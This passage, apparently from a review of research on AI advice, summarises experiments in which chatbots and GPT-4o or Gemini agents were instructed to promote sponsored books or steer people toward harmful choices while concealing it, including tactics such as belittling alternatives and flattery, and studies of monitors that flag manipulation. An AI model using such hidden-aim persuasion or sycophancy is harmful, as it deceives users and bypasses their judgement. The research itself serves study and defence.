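The neutral chatbot did not steer people significantly more than the search page did, so the conversational format alone made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect: if 20 of every 100 people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, it persuaded a net 41 of the other 80. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

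An earlier experiment by Tobias Werner and colleagues, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), also found that a conversational AI could shift consumers' preferences. Salvi and colleagues class it among early studies that used simple two-way choices or constrained laboratory settings. Participants in their own study had thousands of books to choose from and could ask for whatever they liked, which is closer to real shopping.

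The experiment still differs from an important purchase. More than 60% of participants in every condition gave up their chosen book for $1 before they learned about the sponsorship. People who value a book that little have no strong reason to care which one they get, and are probably easier to steer than someone buying a car or a pension. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books online, so suspicious participants could not consult independent reviews. Finally, the researchers told the persuading and concealing chatbots that participants had consented to deception. Without that assurance, a model might be less likely to deceive a real shop's customers.

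### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The overall detection score is the average share of a person's picks that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. It is therefore roughly the share of people who noticed bias multiplied by the share of their picks that were correct. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people noticed bias and 80.1% of their picks were correct, which gives a score of about 17.9%.

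Splitting the score in this way shows that people mostly failed at the first of the four steps, becoming suspicious. Those who became suspicious were usually right about which books the chatbot was pushing. This is more encouraging for vigilance than the results on reasoning questions, where people suspected the adviser but still could not tell which of its answers were wrong. But few people became suspicious. Even if everyone who noticed bias also chose a sponsored book, at least 39% of participants chose a sponsored book from the persuading chatbot and reported no bias.

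Some reports of bias were probably guesses. About 11% of people reported it with the neutral chatbot, and their identifications were not much better than chance. If those reports count as false alarms, people's sensitivity (d') was about 0.5 for the persuading chatbot and about 0.2 for the concealing one. Most people also seem to have been reluctant to call an assistant biased, perhaps because it had been pleasant to use. They rated their experience with the persuading chatbot 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral one and higher than with the search page (3.85), so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect bias would have missed it.

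Concealment reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%, which removed half of the chatbot's effect above the 20% baseline. Shoppers who abandon an assistant at the first sign of bias might therefore limit the harm even if they rarely catch it, because they give the seller a reason to use the weaker method. This works only if enough shoppers notice the stronger method to make it unprofitable, and in this experiment more than three-quarters did not notice it.

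### What the label changed

The labelled chatbot is the most direct test of whether knowing about an adviser's interest protects people. The warning and the labels gave participants the information that Crawford and Sobel's listener needs. They also showed participants which books' descriptions to suspect, as the coloured traffic lights did for the physicians using ChatGPT. Yet 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book.

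That was 5.7 points lower than with the unlabelled persuading chatbot, and the difference was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the 95% confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The comparison is also a little less secure than one within a single experiment, because the researchers ran the labelled condition about two weeks later with newly recruited people. But even a 15-point fall would have left 46% choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the baseline.

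Only 39.9% of people who had read the warning said they had noticed bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot argued. People may instead have noticed the promotion but did not call it bias, because the shop had been open about it. The survey question cannot separate these explanations, so the 35.1% detection score may understate how many people knew which books had sponsors.

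Choosing a labelled book is also not necessarily a mistake. Nobody told participants that the software had picked the sponsored books at random, and publishers may spend more to advertise books they expect readers to like. A label is evidence about the adviser's motive, but only weak evidence about the book's quality. The rational response is to ignore the praise when comparing the books, which is hard to do without another account of the same five books.

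The chatbots' methods made this harder still. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to code every book description for eleven techniques, and checked the coding against human judgements. The persuading chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. It added caveats to the other books 55 points more often and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book. Demonstrably false praise was rare and only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so a reader who checked the chatbot's claims against the catalogue would usually have found nothing false.

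People chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot had made the alternatives sound worse. Caveats about the other books were the strongest predictor, followed by flat descriptions of them and then by appeals to the reader's tastes. The models adapted their techniques to each conversation, so some of these associations may reflect the kind of reader involved. If making the alternatives sound worse does lead people to choose sponsored books, that partly explains why the "Sponsored" label is weak. The label warns readers about the glowing description of the sponsored book, but not about the dull descriptions of the others. This resembles an omission error, because readers were misled partly by having no reason to look at another book.

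### Whether the readers were harmed

Manipulation means steering a person towards a hidden aim in ways that bypass their reasoning. The persuading and concealing chatbots had a hidden aim, but it is less clear whether they bypassed people's reasoning. A remark such as "you said you like slow-burning mysteries, and this is one" gives a reason, and it may be a good one.

Participants had two chances to exchange their book for $1, the first before they knew about the sponsorship. At that point, 37.6% of those who had used the persuading chatbot kept the book, compared with 33.1% of those who had used search. None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. Users of the persuading chatbot were also about as confident as the others that the book suited them. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. The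 share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points with search.

Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. Most people did stand by their choice. Roughly 152 had first kept a book recommended by the persuading chatbot, and 26 of them switched to the dollar after the explanation. This also counts against the idea that the chatbot had pushed people into books they disliked.

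But offering participants a dollar in place of the book is a poor test of harm. Suppose the chatbot steered a reader to a book worth $3 to them, when they would otherwise have found one worth $5. The reader is $2 worse off but will still keep the book rather than take $1. After the explanation, participants could choose only between the same book and the dollar, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred a different book. They may also have valued the book because the chatbot praised it, and learning about the sponsorship would not necessarily change that.

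Choosing the sponsored books at random also limited the damage. A real seller has most reason to promote its most profitable products, which may be overpriced or worse than the alternatives. But a seller that matched its promotions to each customer's tastes might persuade more people and leave them better off. For a cheap novel, the harm to an individual reader was probably small or nonexistent. Redirecting people's choices in the same way would matter much more if the sponsored product were a high-interest loan.

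After the explanation, the share of the labelled group keeping their book fell by 5.0 points, almost exactly as much as among people who had received no warning, even though the labelled group had known about the promotion from the start. Apparently, they had not realised from the labels that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, and learned this from the explanation. Some may also have reacted to the word "manipulation", or to a second invitation to take the money, although a second invitation made little difference in the search condition.

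### When disclosure makes refusal harder

Telling people about a human adviser's conflict of interest can make them more likely to follow bad advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reported this in six experiments on face-to-face advice.

In the first, 120 pairs of strangers took part on a street in Pittsburgh. One member of each pair chose between two lotteries, each decided by a die roll, after the other member recommended one. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred it. In most pairs, the adviser would get a prize only if the chooser took lottery B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing, and the others were told not to mention it.

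The share of choosers who took the worse lottery rose from 42% when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict to 76% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure did make choosers more suspicious. Among those whose adviser recommended lottery B, agreement that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. But discomfort at the thought of turning the adviser down rose from 2.57 to 3.14. The choosers could see all the prizes, so most of them knew which lottery was better. They completed the first two steps, suspicion and recognition, but did not act on what they knew.

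Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the difficulty of refusing a beggar face to face. Once an adviser has said "I get a prize if you choose B", rejecting the advice also means denying the adviser a favour. Choosing lottery B cost people little and gave a stranger a prize, but those who received the disclosure liked their adviser slightly less and were less pleased with their choice, which suggests reluctance more than generosity. The effect persisted with larger prizes. In the second experiment, where the top prize was a $50 voucher, disclosure raised the share choosing the worse lottery from 30% to 75%.

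A person may also follow advice for fear of seeming to distrust the adviser. A patient might decline a clinical trial for many reasons, but once the doctor has mentioned a referral fee, declining can look like accusing the doctor of corruption. The 2013 experiments did not measure this fear, but the same researchers later found it in studies where people imagined a doctor disclosing a personal interest. In those studies, disclosure reduced trust at least as much as it added pressure, and it did not make people more willing to follow the advice. The increase in compliance may therefore depend on a real adviser being present.

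The later experiments in the 2013 series support that explanation, because compliance fell when the researchers made refusal less personal. In one, 77% of choosers took the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict. That fell to 60% when a written note from the researchers disclosed it instead, and to 43% when the note also said that the adviser did not know the chooser had been told. Trust in the advice was about the same in all three groups, so the differences probably came from social pressure.

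Privacy helped too, but did not always remove the effect. When choosers decided after the adviser had left, 42% took the worse lottery with disclosure and 12% without it, though the adviser would still learn the result later from whether a voucher arrived. Other choosers decided in front of the adviser and could then reconsider in private. With disclosure, the share taking the worse lottery fell from 71% to 41%, while without disclosure it stayed at 21%. Among those whose adviser had recommended the worse lottery, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, though the groups were small.

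### Whether people feel the same pressure from a machine

The book experiment didn't measure discomfort at refusing the chatbot, so it didn't directly test whether this pressure carries over. The pressure is probably weaker, because a chatbot doesn't lose a bonus when a shopper ignores it, and few shoppers probably feel they owe its owner a favour. They can reject a recommendation with one click on a different book, with no stranger watching and no need to explain. The "Sponsored" label also came from the shop's interface, much like the researchers' note in the lottery experiments. People found it easiest to refuse a human adviser under these conditions.

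The results fit that expectation. If the label had worked like a personal disclosure, more people should have chosen sponsored books when they saw it, but slightly fewer did. A small amount of social pressure could still have cancelled out part of the label's benefit. People may also have followed the evacuation robot out of politeness, and somebody who has confided in the same chatbot for months might find it harder to refuse than a shopping assistant they have just started using. The original problem also returns whenever a person delivers the AI's advice. If a bank employee presents an AI's recommendation and explains that the bank earns a commission on it, a customer who rejects the recommendation is refusing the employee as well.

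For an ordinary shopping chatbot, a lack of evidence explains the label's failure better than awkwardness does. The choosers in Pittsburgh knew which lottery was better but found it awkward to say no. The readers could say no easily, but almost everything they knew about the five books came from an adviser that was promoting one of them. More distrust would have helped them discount its praise, but they still wouldn't have known which of the other four they would have enjoyed.

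Both research teams therefore propose remedies beyond disclosure. Salvi and colleagues propose that companies separate the part of a system that makes recommendations from the part that earns money, and that independent auditors inspect the instructions a shop gives its chatbot. Sah and colleagues recommend removing conflicts of interest where possible and giving people easier access to unbiased advice. Neither team tested them in the experiments described here. A second assistant with no sponsor could give a shopper advice to compare with the first's, but the shopper would have to know that the same sellers weren't paying it too.

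## Chatbots with hidden aims, and warnings given during the conversation

The shopping chatbot promoted books that were on average as good as the others. Researchers have also told chatbots to steer people towards options that are plainly worse for them, and few of those people mentioned a hidden motive afterwards. If people don't become suspicious by themselves, a second system could watch the conversation and warn them. Two experiments from 2026 tested this.

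### Persuasion, manipulation and flattery

Persuasion covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how the influence works. A rational persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons, so the attempt succeeds only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses that scrutiny, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a common bias. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one kind of manipulation.

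Under this definition, an attempt at manipulation can fail, or succeed without leaving the person worse off. Akbulut and colleagues still count the attempt as a harm because it undermines the person's ability to decide for themselves. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user excessively, doesn't require a hidden aim, since a model can learn it in training. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had been validating users' harmful or delusional statements. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found advice from several language models more sycophantic than advice from people. Sycophancy is a particular problem for anyone relying on distrust, because doubt about an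 adviser often starts with a disagreement, and a sycophantic adviser seldom disagrees with its user. The physicians listening to heart sounds at least had a growing number of disagreements to notice.

### How often people follow ordinary advice

People often follow chatbot advice when nobody is trying to manipulate them, so a high rate of compliance does not by itself show manipulation. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) measured this in a nationally representative UK trial with 6,474 participants. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recount that after a single 20-minute conversation, up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on their health, career or relationships, and more than 60% did so when the stakes were high. *Tailored to you* describes the participants as reporting that they followed the advice, so the figures are self-reported.

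Following good advice is also not a mistake, and people don't follow all the advice they get. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), who varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that few people adopted badly justified advice. Mercier would expect this of people who check arguments. However, checking arguments offers little protection against a chatbot that can find a plausible justification for bad advice.

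### Agents that steer people towards a worse choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose among four options, one good and three harmful. Half the participants made financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker. The harmful products included one that might not exist, one over budget and one with a costly subscription. The other half considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The harmful options there were avoiding the problem, venting about it and blaming oneself.

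Each person rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the person's scores on a short personality test. A neutral agent was told to help the user. A second agent had a hidden instruction to steer the user towards one of the harmful options, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of established psychological tactics.

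| Decision | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Person mentioned a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

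The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral one), but the hidden aim had a large effect in both sets of figures.

Compared with a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden aim raised the share of people who moved to a harmful option by about 33 points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones, and the standardised effect was the same in both (0.68). Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions because more of them moved to a harmful option there, but this was also true of people who talked to the neutral agent. The financial choices may have been harder.

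The last column of the table comes from open comments, since nobody asked participants directly whether the agent had a hidden motive. Some may have had doubts they did not write down. Even so, 76% to 87% of people, depending on the group, called the agents with hidden aims helpful. In financial decisions, adding psychological tactics did not lead more people to a harmful option, though it had a somewhat larger effect on how they rated the options. More people also mentioned a hidden motive when the agent used these tactics (about 11 instead of five, in groups of about 38). If that difference is real, a person watching for obvious tactics would be more likely to catch the agent that used them and miss the one that did not, even though it leads just as many people to a harmful option.

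General distrust of AI offered little protection. People who trusted AI more were slightly more likely to move to a harmful financial option, but this association was not statistically significant.

The participants played an imaginary user and had no money at stake. They chose between unbranded products that did not exist, so they couldn't look up reviews. Someone buying a real fitness tracker could check whether the company existed, which would expose one of the three harmful options. On the other hand, the researchers had screened out people with reported mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might be easier to manipulate.

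### Differences between finance, politics and health

The DeepMind study is much larger, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India, and it included real choices about small sums of money. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The model always had a hidden goal. For one group, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and for another they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the study measured how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material.

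The conversations had the most effect in finance. Both versions of the model changed people's preferred split between the funds more often than the cards did, and got more people to invest a small bonus. On public policy, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on donations.

On health topics, neither version had a significant effect on what people did. The version explicitly instructed to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on medical subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made it duller there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews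 from other users. The weak result therefore does not establish that people are more vigilant about their health.

Results from participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from American volunteers may not hold elsewhere.

The researchers used another language model to count manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, yet both versions changed people's beliefs to about the same extent. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. Those correlations are exploratory, and the model may have used such appeals because a person was already resisting. Still, like Sabour's results, these findings give little support to the idea that people can protect themselves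 by watching for emotional pressure.

### Labelling manipulation as it happens

People in these experiments did not know about the hidden aim. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an interface reveals it. They asked 488 people to seek advice from an agent that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. For example, someone who asked about managing money might meet an agent that pushed risky decisions. Each participant chose a topic on which they had a weak opinion, rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100, exchanged seven to ten messages with the agent, and rated the statement again.

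For 238 of the participants, the interface interrupted the conversation after the agent's third reply to show a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure it used. People could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation and the hidden incentive it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 people talked to the same agent without any of these features.

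People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is probably substantial even at the low end. The remaining movement may have happened before the first notice, which came after the agent had sent three replies.

The disclosures worked better than the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment. They told people much more, including which words to distrust and what aim those words served. People could also easily reject the agent's position by keeping the opinion they started with, whereas readers choosing among five unfamiliar books had no prior opinion to keep.

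Participants who saw the disclosures trusted the agent's intentions much less (3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0) and rated its advice as more biased. The disclosures also reduced their intention to act on the advice, but by less than they lowered their opinion of the agent's ethics. The disclosures did not make participants argue openly with the agent. Participants who saw them just carried on the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%. The more often participants went along with the agent, the further they moved towards its aim, though this may be because people who were hard to persuade objected more from the start.

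The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about distrust as a safeguard because every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so no one had the chance to reject honest advice by mistake. The disclosures may have helped people distinguish good arguments from bad ones, or they may have led people to discount everything the agent wrote, and either effect would produce the same 78%. A single notice that the chatbot was manipulative might have worked as well as all the tags and explanations, but no group received only the notice. Some participants may also have chosen their second rating to match what they thought a sensible person would say after such a warning.

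### A briefing beforehand or a warning at the time

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared two ways to make people suspicious. One is a briefing about manipulative techniques before people meet any, which psychologists call inoculation or prebunking. The other is a warning shown as soon as a suspicious message appears. Unlike the briefing, the warning interrupts people during the conversation, but it doesn't rely on them to spot the techniques themselves.

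In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a presentation on social media. Its replies were mostly helpful, but ten of the 28 contained what designers call a dark pattern, a technique that steers users in ways that may conflict with their interests. The five kinds were being sycophantic, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, introducing unrequested topics without saying so, and encouraging something harmful. After each dark pattern, the user accepted or rejected the chatbot's recommendation. Users could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

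A separate language model monitored the conversation. In the groups with immediate warnings, when the model detected a dark pattern, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the type of pattern, and invited the user to reconsider. Half of these users could dismiss the warning, and half had to write a reply before they could continue. Having to reply is a form of cognitive forcing, which had mixed results with doctors. One of the two briefed groups also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

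| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative messages flagged (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning and required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount, although the researchers had predicted that warnings that required a reply would work best. In one decision, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissible warnings.

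Each group had only 30 people, so the ranking of the four methods is much less certain than that headline suggests. The 18-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points, and the dismissible warnings did not do significantly better than the warnings that required a reply. Compliance in the two briefed groups combined was about 12 points lower than in the group without help, with a standard error of about 4 points. This comparison was unplanned, but it suggests that briefings worked too and that the groups were too small to show this separately. Skitka's students also benefited from learning about the errors they were likely to make.

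If requiring a reply did weaken the warning, frequent interruptions may be the reason. The monitor raised about 13 alarms in 28 chatbot replies for that group, so people had to respond to it almost every other turn. They could type anything, of any length, to dismiss the dog. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may draw attention away from examining the message, but they did not measure attention.

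### Resisting without recognising

Overall, 80% of participants flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, and the typical participant flagged none whatever help they had received. People who received dismissible warnings flagged barely more messages than people without help, and afterwards did not report noticing more manipulation. But they followed the chatbot's steer less often, so they seem to have resisted it without recognising much of the manipulation.

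People can also notice a problem with advice and still follow it. They flagged claims to human feelings or memories more than any other pattern (14.0%), but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them often chose the promoted product anyway. Sah's participants in Pittsburgh knew which lottery was better and still took the worse one.

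Flagging is an imperfect measure of recognition, however, because it took an extra click and did not benefit the user. Someone who had just watched a cartoon dog bark at a message, or had written a reply about it, had little reason to flag it too. The people with immediate warnings had also not been told what to look for. Some of them probably recognised more than they flagged, but their answers in the final survey suggest not much more.

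Sycophancy had the highest compliance of the five patterns (77.0%), and people flagged it only 4.0% of the time. This result does not show that flattery is the most powerful form of manipulation, because nobody received the same suggestion without the compliment. The chatbot's message contained a compliment and one suggestion, and people may have followed the suggestion because it was good. In the UK trial, up to 79% of people followed ordinary advice, so 77% may be no more than the usual rate.

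Compliance was lowest (29.3%) when the chatbot favoured a brand. In those decisions, people chose between two named alternatives, and when the alternatives were hotels, they could look up prices and ratings. This may have made the chatbot's praise easier to question.

### When the check depends on the monitor

A person who refuses whenever the monitor gives a warning can distinguish good advice from bad only as well as the monitor does. For people who received dismissible warnings, the monitor flagged about 87% of the planned dark patterns and wrongly flagged about 23% of the other replies. This gives a d' of about 1.9, compared with about 1.5 for the intensive-care doctors. So a user who relied entirely on this monitor could do better than most of the people in the experiments described so far.

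About one in three of the monitor's alarms was false, even though more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative. Real chatbots probably manipulate people much less often. If one reply in 100 were manipulative and the monitor were just as accurate, then in 1,000 replies it would catch about nine of the ten manipulative ones and raise about 224 false alarms, or about 25 for each correct one. People tend to stop noticing repeated warnings even when they are accurate, and few would keep paying attention to warnings that were nearly always false.

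A monitor can also cause omission errors if users assume that any message it doesn't flag is safe. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could make people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they ought to leave. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show how many would have left.

DISARM avoided the problem of accuracy by having the manipulative agent record which technique and incentive it was about to use, and taking the tags from that record. A real manipulator would not supply this record, so a practical version would need to detect manipulation from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and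 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, hardly better than chance.

The monitor in the dog experiment may have done better because it only had to recognise five kinds of message that the researchers had designed to be distinct. DeepMind's judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples of manipulative techniques but 57.3% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Much of the harm in Sabour's experiment came from an agent that had a hidden aim but was given no particular techniques to use. A monitor that reads only the conversation may not flag such an agent when it makes a friendly, well-argued case for the wrong product.

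These experiments leave open whether warnings make people distrust AI in general. In the DISARM experiment, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but by then the researchers had told everyone that the agent was manipulative. Belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the disclosures. In the dog experiment, trust in AI did not differ significantly between the five groups, though these were small. More reassuringly, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 people, in which briefings helped people tell reliable material from misinformation without making them distrust everything. Most of that evidence concerns posts and articles rather than conversations.

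A better test would give the same warnings, including the false alarms a real monitor would produce, to people talking to an honest chatbot and count how much good advice they rejected. Neither warning experiment did this. The 18-point fall in compliance covers only the decisions the chatbot was steering, so people may also have rejected good advice after a false alarm.

The monitor's warnings change what people do without making them noticeably more aware of why. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a company with its own interests could use the same design to steer users. The company would also see every conversation and could learn which users are easiest to influence. In the dog experiment, people who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to comply and less likely to report manipulation. The researchers therefore want independent auditors to inspect monitors as well as chatbots,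 and the monitor to run on the user's own device, though their prototype ran on the researchers' server.

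## Teachers and officials who review algorithmic decisions, and the laws that rely on them

An algorithm may suggest a student's mark or a loan applicant's score, which a teacher or official reviews before it counts. The student or applicant may never see the suggestion. Several laws rely on these reviewers to catch mistakes, and many reviewers are sceptical of the algorithms. Their scepticism protects the student or applicant only if it leads them to reject the outputs that are wrong.

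### The same wrong mark under two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, with a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct. Every exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. This was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Each teacher then decided on their own mark.

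| Fair mark | Average error when a colleague had suggested 5 | Average error when an AI had suggested 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (suggestion too harsh) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 (suggestion too lenient) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, the AI label made teachers less accurate. After adjustment for teachers' backgrounds, the label added 0.30 points to their error (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% increase. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

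Most of the error had nothing to do with AI. Teachers could find the fair mark by counting ticks, yet they ended up about 1.4 points away from it even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. When a mark was three points too harsh, they corrected a little over half of the error if they thought it was a colleague's and a little under half if they thought it was the AI's. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that a number people see first influences their own estimate even when they have better information.

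### Why the teachers' distrust did not help

On a scale from −5 to 5, the teachers rated their willingness to let an AI grade at −1.03 on average, and the ethics of doing so at −1.33. They also rated the AI that had supposedly given the mark as less able than a human colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

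The experiment does not quite show that, because the researchers varied the label and not the teachers' distrust. When the grader's marks were lenient, teachers who thought less of the grader tended to give fairer marks, so distrust may have helped some of them.

Goulas and colleagues think the teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks, which they interpret as teachers leaving the AI's mark alone because they thought it more able. But the same teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when its mark was harsh, although the gap was smaller than with lenient marks. If the label lowered teachers' opinion of the grader, it cannot have made them more deferential by raising that opinion. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so those who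 had let the grader's mark stand had a reason to rate the grader highly.

A simpler explanation, consistent with the averages, is that the AI label made teachers a little stricter. If few teachers went past the fair mark, those who saw the label gave slightly lower marks in both cases, about 6.4 instead of 6.6 for the good work and 3.8 instead of 3.9 for the poor work. This would have moved the good work's mark further from the fair one and the poor work's mark slightly closer to it. The second difference could easily be due to chance, but the true difference could also be as large as the first. Greater strictness would be a change in the teachers' threshold, not in how well they recognised a wrong mark.

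The teachers' doubts were also mostly about a different kind of mistake. Of those who wrote comments expressing reservations, three in four worried that an AI would overlook a student's circumstances, such as illness or abuse at home. That worry gives a teacher no particular reason to suspect that the AI has miscounted ticks.

The AI label had its clearest effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but Horowitz and Kahn similarly found that some familiarity with AI was associated with more automation bias. Silicon Canals points out that 8% of the participants had a doctorate, compared with roughly 2% of Greek schoolteachers, a difference that may matter.

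Each teacher marked one exercise in an online survey, and no real student received the mark. The checklist also made the task much easier than ordinary marking. Goulas and colleagues chose an easy task to isolate the effect of the label, and they acknowledge that ambiguity and tiredness could make teachers either more or less dependent on an AI.

### Why people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes prefer them

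Earlier experiments had found that people sometimes reject algorithms too readily and sometimes prefer them. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In several of their experiments, people predicted how well business students would do and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's. Those who had first seen how far off the model's predictions were became less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. They seemed to lose confidence in the model over mistakes they would tolerate from a person.

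Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make estimates, such as the weight of someone in a photograph, and then gave them numerical advice. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professional forecasters, however, gave the algorithm's advice less weight and were less accurate as a result.

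Two differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. The first is whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants had not, and Dietvorst's participants chose the model much more readily when they had not seen it perform. The second is whose judgement the algorithm was compared with. People's preference for algorithms is strongest when the alternative is another person's judgement and weaker when it is their own. The Greek teachers had seen no record of the AI's mistakes, and the researchers compared their response to it with their response to a colleague, so both conditions favoured deference.

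People do not always reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, though. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how it worked. Robinette's volunteers also followed the robot that had just lost its way.

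More recent work suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is overconfidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people to check facts with the help of AI predictions and compared their answers with those of an ideal reasoner who weighed each piece of evidence correctly. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They could have underestimated the AI's accuracy, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls "AI neglect", or overestimated the quality of their own information. Overconfidence in their own information explained more of the problem.

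A reviewer who often overrules an AI may therefore be overrating their own judgement rather than distrusting the AI, and a warning about the AI would not correct that. People in this experiment also made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, so an organisation's staff could reject plenty of advice without anyone looking closely at the AI's most confident mistakes.

### Overrides that follow the reviewer's preferences

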